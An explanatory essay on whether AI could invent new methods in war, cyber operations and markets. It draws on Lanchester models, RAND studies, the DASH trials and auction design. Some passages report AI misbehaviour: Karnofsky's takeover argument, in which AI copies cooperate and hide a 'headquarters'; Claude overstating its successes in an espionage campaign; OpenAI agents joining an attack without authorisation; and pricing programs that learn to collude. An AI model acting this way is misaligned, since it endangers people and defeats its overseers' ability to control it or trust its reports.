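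Surprise mattered most in Peru. Pizarro met the emperor Atahualpa in the town square of Cajamarca on 16 November 1532. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* recounts that 168 Spaniards ambushed Atahualpa there and massacred his guards. Cortés had already seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma in a similar way. Kokotajlo has suggested that the Spanish had an advantage because they had far more experience of meeting unfamiliar peoples. The Incas understood deception, but they had never dealt with foreigners who planned to capture an empire by capturing its ruler at a first meeting.

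The seizure of Atahualpa was therefore a method the Spanish had already tested but the Inca had never faced. Whether a method counts as new here depends on what informed experts knew, and in 1532 Spanish and Inca experts had no shared body of knowledge. The same could happen if an AI system ran thousands of private simulations and learned tactics its opponents had never encountered.

Restall thinks the Spanish would very likely have failed if any one of disease, native disunity or steel had been missing. If he is right, steel can't be credited with a third of the victory, because each factor depended on the others. HistoryNet gives more credit to Cortés's generalship and points out that better weapons didn't make his victories easy. Restall also notes that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, so judging Spanish strategy by Cortés and Pizarro counts only the winners. *Myths of military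 revolution* extends the argument to Asia and Africa, where Europeans before the Industrial Revolution relied on local support and deferred to powerful states.

Kokotajlo, who draws a more careful lesson than Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He sees conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory attracts more allies for the next battle. That requires only a moderate advantage in weapons, and no methods beyond human understanding.

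The comparison partly fails because the Aztecs and Incas had no way to attack Spain, whereas a modern state could attack its rival's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues base their main proposal on this possibility, expecting states to threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence. The Incas also adapted once they had time. Dyck cites evidence that they captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

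### Who can adopt a new method

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) why some innovations spread quickly while others stay with their inventors. According to his adoption-capacity theory, the more money and organisational change an innovation requires, the fewer rivals can copy it and the longer the first user's lead lasts.

Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and organizational change, so very few navies used them effectively. Suicide bombing costs little, but Horowitz found that older militant groups with established ways of operating adopted it more slowly than new ones. Cheap drones spread fast because soldiers could build them from commercial parts and use them in small units without reorganizing the whole army.

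The theory implies that an AI system's ideas would help some armies much more than others. A new way to jam a drone might reach every unit overnight as a software update. A plan that made tank brigades or senior commanders unnecessary would meet the same resistance as earlier reforms, however good its reasoning. AI could reduce the difference between armies by training people and managing the change, but it can't make officers give up their commands. A state with a weaker AI and a more flexible army might gain more from a new method than the state that discovered it.

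### Plans that commanders cannot follow

An army may also be unwilling to carry out a plan that its commanders don't understand. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect AI plans to become harder to understand as they become more creative. Explanations may not help, because a system can give a reassuring account that has little to do with how it reached its decision. In battle, nobody has time to check. A commander must then choose between trusting a plan that looks wrong and risking defeat by an enemy that trusts its own AI.

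Their historical example is Ulysses Grant's 1863 Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. Grant marched his army deep into Confederate territory without secure supply lines. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and the campaign succeeded.

Grant's plan was much less alien than the comparison suggests. As a young officer he had served under Winfield Scott, who left his supply line behind to march on Mexico City in 1847. After Confederate cavalry burned his main depot in December 1862, Grant discovered that his army could live off the surrounding country. Sherman understood the plan and thought it too risky, whereas an officer who receives an incomprehensible plan from a machine can't judge its risk.

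Hill and Blair propose to replace explanation with independent checks, just as artillery units fire only after separate aiming calculations closely agree. Several AI systems, built in different ways, would work on the same problem. If they agreed, the plan would go to the commander; otherwise, people would investigate.

This would catch many errors, provided the systems didn't share training data and blind spots. But it would also tend to filter out new methods. If each of three independent systems has a one-in-five chance of thinking of an unusual plan, all three will think of it less than 1% of the time. When only one or two propose it, the plan would count as a disagreement and go to the people who couldn't understand it. A better check would give one system's plan to the others and ask them to defeat it, since finding a flaw in a plan is often easier than inventing the plan.

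Sherman obeyed because he knew Grant and had seen him win. An AI system could earn similar trust by succeeding in exercises and in small operations where failure would not be disastrous. But each success in the field would also show the enemy how the system fights.

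## What speed and numbers change in war and cyber operations

Acting sooner or with more weapons usually means carrying out a known strategy better, but some methods work only above a certain speed or scale. A missile warning, for example, saves lives only if it arrives before the missile, so a delay of two minutes can make it useless.

### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of a battle fought with aimed fire. Let *A* and *B* be the number of units on each side, and let *a* and *b* be the rate at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

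- d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*
- d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*, which means that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant during the battle. A side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and the enemy must destroy more targets to defeat it.

Suppose 600 units of quality 1 fight 100 units of quality 25. The larger force has a strength of 1 × 600², or 360,000, and the smaller one has 25 × 100², or 250,000. The larger force wins with √110,000, or about 332, units left. It loses 268 units to destroy 100, so this way of fighting makes sense only if its units are cheap.

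The 600 also have to fight together. If the smaller force can catch them in two groups of 300, it destroys the first group with 80 units left and the second with about 53 left. Generals have tried to catch their enemies divided since ancient times, so the result can change without either side using a new method. An AI system that brought hundreds of units to the right place together, as the Dota agents did with a few, could decide the battle.

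The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy, switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one, and fights to the end. If units instead fire into an area without aiming, a larger force also presents more targets, and strength is only quality multiplied by numbers. The 100 better units would then win with 76 left. Numbers also give less of an advantage when troops spread out and use cover, as in Biddle's modern system. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes found in 2004 that none of the basic versions of Lanchester's equations fitted the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes well. The law is more useful for showing how numbers can matter than for predicting a particular battle.

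*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) explains that missiles need a different model from Lanchester's, which assumes a continuous stream of fire, because missiles arrive in salvos and the other side can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, wrote equations for salvos. Suppose three ships face six identical ones, each ship can launch eight missiles and shoot down three, and one hit sinks a ship. If the three ships fire first, they launch 24 missiles. The six ships shoot down 18, and the other six missiles are enough to sink them all. Under Lanchester's square law, the larger fleet would have won with about five ships left. Hughes's advice was to "fire effectively first", which depends on finding the enemy and deciding to shoot before the enemy does.

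Davis applies this to small drones in Ukraine. He estimates that more than 130 can be built for the price of one Javelin antitank missile, and that an operator can attack a tank six times before it comes close enough to shoot back. If each attack has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the six succeeds is 47%, and if each has a 20% chance, it is 74%. Attacking tanks with explosives is an old method, but attacks in such numbers force troops to move differently. Davis says troops have to cross the area within drone range in small groups, come together at the last moment and scatter again.

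### RAND's four competitions

Burdette and six colleagues at RAND examined the question of mass in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (January 2026). The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the study's drone example. One side has 300 autonomous fighters, and the other has 950 cheaper drones, each one-ninth as lethal as a fighter. By the square law, the fighters have a strength of 810,000 and the drones 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left.

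The ratio of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the propeller-driven American P-51D. The RAND team thinks this is probably about as large an advantage as anyone could have over a capable rival. Their conclusion depends heavily on that guess. If an aircraft were 100 times as lethal as its opponents, the enemy would need ten times as many aircraft to match it. The record of human engineering can't rule out such an aircraft, and people who expect new methods from a superintelligence think it might design one.

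The study estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. If two air forces spent the same amount, one on J-20s and the other on drones, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times (4.7²) as lethal as a drone for the fleets to be evenly matched. Drones don't need cockpits or training flights, and an air force can store them for years, like missiles. It still needs enough launch sites, fuel and communications to get 950 of them into the same battle. Winning by numbers is a familiar method, but AI could make it affordable for air forces that gave it up because pilots and modern jets cost so much.

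The team expects armies that use AI to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local commanders decide how to reach them, because headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't. It doesn't expect AI to lead to a single machine general directing everything or to swarms that decide for themselves.

Burdette and colleagues recommend that the US military use AI to support "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Officers have known about the first three for generations. According to ScienceBlog, the study also suggests that the side that reorganises its forces best may gain the advantage, even if its rival has cleverer algorithms.

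### Automated deception

Numbers and speed come closest to producing a new method when they are used for deception. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist, who also worked on the RAND study, describes "fog-of-war machines", systems that hide a country's forces by confusing the enemy's sensors and analysts. Karadeniz (2025), in a review with the same title, lists some of their components, including false radio signals, deceptive radar returns, altered images, and objects designed to fool image-recognition software. ScienceBlog describes how an AI system could coordinate the deception by directing swarms of decoys, moving troops when no satellite was overhead, and sometimes revealing real forces to add to the confusion.

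Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and 900 decoys that look the same to the enemy. An attacker who fires 200 missiles at random, one at each suspected launcher, would hit about 20 real ones. But if better sensors let the attacker rule out 90% of the decoys, only 190 suspected launchers remain, and the attacker has enough missiles to fire at all of them. Large numbers of cheap decoys are therefore sufficient only if they also behave convincingly while the enemy watches, which requires constant coordination.

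Deception can work without the enemy believing any particular lie. Karadeniz describes Geist's idea of "engineered multistability", in which every report fits several reasonable explanations that the enemy can't quickly confirm or reject. Methods that might find a submarine could also help it hide. Lin adds that the hiding side knows its own forces better and can test its tricks against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess what it will meet.

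Experts would have listed deception as an option long before any of this. Lin compares it to the metal strips and jamming that bombers used against radar, and to the decoys that missiles carry against missile defences. Geist described the automated version in 2023, so the idea was public before any army is known to have used it in full. Objects that fool image-recognition software are a more recent idea, since they had no purpose until armies used such software.

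Automating military deception would do more than save labour, because human staff working more slowly couldn't achieve the same effect. The Allied deception before the Normandy landings took months, and human staff couldn't do that for every battalion every day. Extra time wouldn't help them, because a deception has to react while the enemy is looking. For example, a false headquarters that takes an hour to answer a radio call won't fool anyone for long.

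It is still unclear how far continuous, automated deception would force opponents to change their methods. Ukraine's wooden copies of rocket launchers drew Russian cruise missiles in 2022, and Russia sends decoy drones alongside explosive ones to wear out Ukrainian air defences. Even these simple deceptions make the other side waste weapons or spend time checking. If a continuous, automated version works, armies that rely on AI to find targets may have to go back to slower methods such as spies and scouts. Continuous deception would then be a known idea that had become usable, like the head-on gunshot in the simulated dogfight.

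The implications are greatest for nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's fear that the prospect of superintelligence could lead to a disarming strike. Better sensors alone wouldn't settle that dispute if the targeted side used AI to hide its weapons.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

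Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than humans. He sets aside why they would want to, and assumes that they can do whatever a person working remotely could do and that they cooperate with each other against people.

Karnofsky's estimate is based on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computation than running one copy. Whoever trains the first human-level system can therefore use the same computers to run many copies. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, those computers could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's figure, which he bases on a report by Ajeya Cotra, is several hundred million. He compares this to 5–10% of the world's working-age population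 and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, which might bring their number into the billions.

Karnofsky compares AI systems to a rapidly growing population of skilled people, as large as Earth's, who live on another planet and try to bring down civilisation over the internet. They would use familiar methods such as hacking, blackmail, trading on financial markets and paying people to help. He also expects AI systems to do research on weapons, which could produce new methods, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

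The argument from numbers depends heavily on the AI systems all cooperating. If half of them helped people against the other half, a large total would not be enough to win. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI, but he thinks the objection fails if the systems share goals that people don't. Copies of one model also share its weaknesses, so they provide less variety than the same number of humans would.

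Karnofsky also concedes that AI systems would be vulnerable as long as people could attack or switch off the sites that hold most of their servers. They would need what he calls a headquarters, where they could run computers and factories safely. He suggests that they might persuade people to rent property for them, secretly use a company's own servers, or make a deal with a government. Each is possible but would take time and leave evidence that investigators could find. AI systems that could still be shut down would have to avoid attention before they could use their numbers.

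### Supply, production and travel time

Thinking faster doesn't make anything move faster. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, explained a similar limit for computers in 1967. If planning takes a fraction *p* of an operation's total time, and AI makes planning *s* times as fast, the whole operation becomes only

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose an operation takes ten days, with two days of planning and eight days of moving troops and supplies. Making the planning 400 times as fast reduces the total to slightly more than eight days, so the operation becomes only 1.25 times as fast.

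Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 shows that a fast strike can require slow preparation. Ukrainian agents hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to four air bases deep inside Russia, and launched them within minutes of each other. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken more than 18 months to prepare. Better software could have flown the drones, and some of them reportedly used AI to keep going when they lost their signal, but it could not have made the trucks' journey across Russia much shorter.

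Production can be an even tighter limit. Davis reports that the United States makes about 50,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month, while one Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 drones in the same time. Ukraine can afford about four million drones a year. A good planner might recommend switching from shells to drones, but would still have to wait for new factories and for supplies of motors, batteries and explosives. AEI's *The Future of War* warns against assuming that the United States will have enough of its most advanced weapons for long enough to end a future war on its own terms.

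An AI system that controlled robots and factories could reduce some of these delays. It would first have to build them or take them over, which is why Karnofsky gives so much attention to a headquarters.

### The Air Force planning trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has compared AI systems and human staff in a series of trials called DASH. Both produce courses of action, short plans for using given aircraft, weapons and other resources to deal with a particular problem. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that in the first trial AI made the work seven times as fast, with no more mistakes than people made. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the results of the third trial.

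| Trial | Human staff | AI |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute; 97% of plans viable for the best system |

In DASH-2, the AI produced roughly 400 times as many plans per minute as human staff, but Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of its plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* described the software as about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because human staff working in a hurry also make many errors, as the 48% in DASH-3 shows.

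DASH-3 compared typical human performance with the best of seven teams' AI systems, and the best of seven would look good partly by chance. Breaking Defense (2026) reports more cautiously that at least one system was faster than the human staff and made fewer errors. Henley adds that the simulation didn't fully include the weather, so people had to announce events such as closed airfields. DASH-3 is therefore a weak test of whether the software had stopped making the previous trial's weather errors. One participating officer called some of the AI plans "80% solutions" and useful starting points.

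The importance of saving 18 minutes depends on what the plan is for. If aircraft need an hour to reach a target, cutting planning from 19 minutes to one only improves a known method, by shortening the whole attack from 79 minutes to 61. If a missile will arrive in ten minutes, the same cut makes a known method possible, because the human plan would come too late, while the AI plan leaves nine minutes to act.

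No published result measures whether a plan was original. Officers judged whether the plans would work, so a plan copied from a textbook could get full marks. Two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 for each problem. Some may have been ideas no staff officer would have considered, but an officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the solutions to a single problem. The Air Force could test whether AI produces new methods by asking experienced planners to write down every option they can think of before they see the software's answers.

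The Air Force held a larger trial, called MASH, in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that early trends again showed much faster decisions, although analysts were still working on the data. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports another DASH trial in September. A senior Air Force official predicts that AI will transform war games as well (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). War games may be a better place to look for new methods because they let an opponent respond. The US Navy learned how to use aircraft carriers partly through its games in the 1920s.

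### Targeting in recent wars

Armed forces already use AI to choose targets in war. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran that began that February. AI tools helped them combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages (the aircraft and weapons for a particular attack). Forces have also used AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela.

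A campaign that large doesn't require AI. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq carried out more than 40,000 air strikes in 43 days with much simpler computers. The number of people needed has changed more. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people in an American army corps, using a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System, could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

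AI has also helped to protect forces in combat. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force special operations, said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026). He said necessity had led his command to apply machine-learning tools that were already available.

In Gaza, greater speed changed which attacks were practical. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his forces had once found about 50 targets a year there and that an AI system had produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021. The Israeli magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in April 2024 that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. They also said the army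 used to reserve strikes on family homes for senior commanders but extended them to junior members of Hamas in the war that began in 2023. The military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for checking information.

Bombing people in their homes wasn't a new method, and commanders chose to relax the rules. But if the officers' account is right, carrying out the policy on that scale required a much longer list of targets than a staff finding 50 a year could have produced. The case also shows that faster work isn't always better execution, since a 20-second check will miss many mistakes.

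No public account of these wars describes an AI system proposing a plan that experienced officers hadn't thought of, though such a plan may remain secret. In the known uses, AI did ordinary staff work quickly, while people devised the most original operations of the period, such as the truck-borne attack on Russian bombers.

If every stage becomes faster, armies may have to change how they are organised. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the present American staff system, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too slow for decisions that AI can prepare in minutes, and recommends smaller staffs built around AI. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre considers a more extreme possibility, a "singularity" in which fighting becomes too fast for people to follow. Commanders would then have to decide in advance how their machines should respond to each other, because they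 couldn't intervene during the fighting. That would change how people control a war, even if each individual action were familiar. It is more likely in missile defence or cyber operations than in a ground campaign, where travel and supply still limit the pace.

### Cyber operations

Software travels almost instantly and costs almost nothing to copy, so speed and numbers should help most in cyber operations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-documented early case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People stepped in at four to six important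 decisions in each campaign.

The group used known techniques and mostly widely available tools, and a skilled team could have done the same things more slowly. Claude's output also overstated its successes and sometimes included passwords that didn't work, so people had to check it. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for anyone to verify its account. If Anthropic's figures are right, a few operators can attack many organisations at once when a machine does most of the work.

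The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far they can get without help in The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. With a fixed amount of computation, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten attempts. A newer version did so in six of ten attempts in May.

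Small improvements in reliability can produce this kind of jump. If every step had to succeed at the first attempt, a model that completed each step 90% of the time would finish all 32 steps only 3% of the time. At 96.3% it would finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% about 60%. In real attempts, the steps differ in difficulty and a model can try again. But the example shows how an attack can go from usually failing to usually succeeding without the attacker learning any new method.

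The range can't show whether a model would invent one. The institute's staff built it with weaknesses they already knew about, so a model that completes it has found a path people put there. It also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success is therefore better evidence of how well a model carries out a long attack than of how it would do against a well-protected organisation.

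Models have found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had discovered a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Looking for mistakes in code is an old method, so experts could have named the method in advance, but not the flaw itself. Exhaustive searching often surprises people this way, and a defender who didn't know about the flaw would have had no specific protection against it.

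In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part without authorisation in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is evidence that AI systems can coordinate in large numbers.

Speed matters in cyber operations partly because attackers and defenders are often racing each other. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. If an organisation takes 14 days to install the fix and attackers need 20 days to exploit the flaw, the organisation is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the same organisation is exposed for 13 days, although nobody has changed their methods. It would have to install fixes much faster or find another way to protect itself.

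AI could help defenders just as much. ScienceBlog reports that the RAND team thinks it might eventually favour them, by helping programmers remove mistakes before they release their software. Defenders now have to protect everything, because an attacker has to find only one flaw. If there were fewer flaws to find, having more attackers would be less of an advantage. The team also warns that the AI systems guarding a network become targets, and an attacker who takes control of one may gain access to everything it protects.

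## New methods in markets and economic policy

Merchants developed most of the older economic methods gradually, by trial and error. More recently, economists have designed some markets before anyone traded in them. A more intelligent inventor could do far more of this design work, but would still have to find out how people respond.

### Trial and error, and design

Italian merchants developed the bill of exchange between about 1150 and 1350. A merchant in Florence who owed money in Bruges paid a local banker, who wrote an order for a partner in Bruges to pay the debt in the local currency. Nobody had to carry coins across Europe, and the exchange rate could conceal interest, which the Church forbade. Roughly another 250 years passed before traders routinely transferred bills to others by signing the back.

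The joint-stock company, which pools money from many investors who can sell their shares, also developed in stages. Early investors in the English East India Company, founded in 1600, paid for single voyages and took their money out when the ships came home. The Dutch East India Company was due to repay its first investors in 1612, but its directors kept the money, so anyone who wanted to cash out had to sell their shares. The company could then pay for forts and ships that would take decades to earn back their cost. Limited liability, which protects investors from losing more than they put in, became generally available in Britain only in 1855.

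Thought alone contributed little to either method. Each step solved a problem that traders had already run into, and nobody seems to have planned the modern company. A clever person in 1200 could have understood a share or a bill, but couldn't have known which promises distant partners would keep or which courts would enforce them.

The US spectrum auctions of 1994 drew much more on theory. The Federal Communications Commission had previously given radio licences away through hearings and lotteries. Economists had proposed selling them since the 1950s, but the licences were hard to price separately, because one for New York is worth more to a phone company that also holds Philadelphia. Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee proposed selling all the licences at once, in rounds, with every licence open to bids until a round brought no new bids on any of them. Milgrom and Wilson added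 a rule that bidders who stopped bidding would lose the right to bid later, so that nobody could wait and watch. The first auction sold ten paging licences for $617 million.

This format was new, but its designers drew on experiments and experience as well as theory. Charles Plott of Caltech tested versions of it on volunteers. The designers also learned what to avoid from New Zealand's second-price auctions of 1990, in which the winner paid the runner-up's bid and one firm that had bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6. American bidders later found a weakness in the new format. In 1996 a company ended some of its bids with the digits 378 to warn a rival away from licence number 378, and the commission eventually restricted bids to preset amounts.

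Kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donors are a poor match for them. In 1986 the transplant surgeon Felix Rapaport suggested that two such pairs could swap donors. In 2004 Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver showed how to organise swaps among many pairs, using a rule for trading houses that Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf had published in 1974. Under this rule, everyone points to the owner of the house they like best. At least one closed loop must form, and the people in it trade and leave. The rest repeat the process. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences.

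Surgeons wanted all the operations in a swap to happen at the same time, so that no donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney. Large loops would have needed too many operating theatres, so the economists redesigned the system around small loops. The matching rule and the proof that participants can't gain by lying came from theory, while doctors supplied the idea of swaps and the practical limits. When Rapaport proposed swaps in 1986, the rule had been in print for 12 years, but nobody combined the two for another 18. An AI system that had read both literatures might have combined them that year.

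### What recombination and harder ideas imply

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) builds a theory of economic growth on combinations like this one, in which old ideas are joined to form new ones. An economy with *n* ideas has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 give 19,900. Finding out whether each pair is useful takes research. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament of his light bulb. The number of combinations soon outgrows any research budget, so Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones.

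This is encouraging for a much more capable inventor, since a machine could help evaluate ideas faster. But most combinations are useless. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, recalls that the economist George Akerlof compared the useless ones to "chicken ice cream".

Jones calculates how much the best idea improves as people evaluate more of them. After *K* evaluations, the chance that the next idea will beat the best one so far is about 1/*K*. Suppose the chance that an idea's quality exceeds *z* is e^(−θ*z*), where a larger θ means that good ideas are rarer. Setting this equal to 1/*K* gives the quality of the best idea:

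*z* ≈ (ln *K*)/θ

Evaluating a million times as many ideas therefore adds a fixed amount to the quality of the best one. If people had already tried every combination of 20 ingredients, which is about a million recipes, an AI system with a million times their capacity could try every combination of 40 and find a recipe twice as good. If people had already tried every combination of 200, the system could extend the search only to 220, and the best recipe would improve by only 10%.

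In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, including Jones, measured how much research effort progress takes in computer chips, seed yields, medicine and the economy as a whole. In every case, progress required more and more researchers, according to the summary in Not Boring's *What do you do with an idea*. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

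"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that, across the whole US economy, each 1% rise in productivity makes the next one about 3% harder to achieve. At that rate, a permanent hundredfold increase in research effort would eventually make productivity about 4.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been.

These estimates come from human researchers, who have to study for longer as knowledge accumulates. An AI system could avoid much of that delay, so its returns might fall more slowly. In *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies*, Clancy (2018) used more than 80 years of US patents to test a model with two opposing effects. Inventors use up the best combinations, but they also learn which technologies work together, which makes new combinations possible. A faster inventor would speed up both effects, and would benefit most in fields where it can test ideas on a computer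 instead of building each one, as Edison had to with his filaments.

### Programs that design taxes and auctions

A program can search for economic methods only if it can score them. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated economy to do the scoring. One neural network acted as a government and set income tax rates. Others acted as taxpayers and learned to balance their after-tax income against the effort of working. Each side kept adjusting to the other during training.

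In the first economy, 100 taxpayers chose only how much to work. The economist Emmanuel Saez had already derived the best tax rates for this kind of economy, and the program found almost the same ones, which was a useful check that the method worked.

In the second economy, four or ten agents moved around a map, gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses over ten tax years. Nobody has a formula for the best taxes in such an economy. With four agents, a measure of total welfare was about 8% higher under the program's taxes than under Saez's formula, and the product of equality and productivity was about 12% higher. With ten agents, the gains were about 2% and 8.6%.

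With four agents, the program put its highest marginal rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and much lower rates on incomes just below and just above that range. Such a schedule might work partly because skilled builders bought their materials from poorer agents. When the tax on high incomes rose, the builders bought less, the price of materials fell and the poorer agents earned less. Saez's formula leaves out these effects of one person's choices on another's income.

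Agents also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 39 and 160 coins and 10% on the rest. An agent who earns 130 coins in each of two years pays 98.8 coins in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 260 in the second pays 74.4.

The schedule was new in that existing theory didn't produce it, although nobody had asked tax experts beforehand what they would try. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the schedule's advantage depends on how the designers measure welfare and on agents having no responses beyond those in the simulation. The simulated agents couldn't emigrate or hire an accountant, for example. Zheng and colleagues say their results aren't ready for use in real policy.

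Auctions are a better test because economists know more of the answers. *ProportionNet* (2020) recounts that Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 how a seller can earn the most from a single item. Suppose two bidders each value an item at anything between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. A second-price auction earns about $33 on average. Under Myerson's theory, the seller should set a minimum price of $50, which increases the average to about $42. For auctions of several different items, economists have exact answers in only a few cases.

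In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017), Paul Dütting and colleagues trained a neural network called RegretNet to choose an auction's winners and payments from the bids. Training rewarded revenue and penalised "regret", the amount a bidder could gain by lying about what an item was worth to them. RegretNet found nearly optimal auctions for essentially every setting where the optimal auction was already known, and new auctions for settings where it was not.

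Some of RegretNet's auctions earned slightly more than the best possible auction in which nobody gains by lying, because they left bidders a small incentive to lie. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) points out that researchers could only measure this incentive by testing, so they couldn't guarantee that it was small. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026), a computer check confirmed that the RegretNet auctions gave bidders no incentive to lie. They earned more than both Myerson's auction and a second-price auction in 8 of 12 deliberately difficult cases. This is consistent with Myerson's proof, which assumes that one bidder's valuation reveals nothing about another's.

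AI can also produce new knowledge about old methods. *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) used AI-guided search to study a known procedure in which the buyer or the seller, chosen at random, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Firms that set prices are rivals, but all of them earn more if none cuts its price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price. For each combination, the program kept an estimate, *Q*, of long-run profit and updated it after trying that price:

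new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (profit now + δ × best *Q* in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns and δ is the weight it gives to future profit. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices. Their profits ended up 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to high ones. Programs that had no memory, or gave no weight to future profit, priced almost competitively. This suggests that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

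The programs rediscovered a strategy that economists had described decades earlier and cartels had used long before that. They did so without making any agreement, and competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so regulators may have to change their methods.

In a typical set-up, the programs took an average of about 850,000 periods to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told them in plain language to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting that they avoid competing. Pairs of models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the study reports the same result with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

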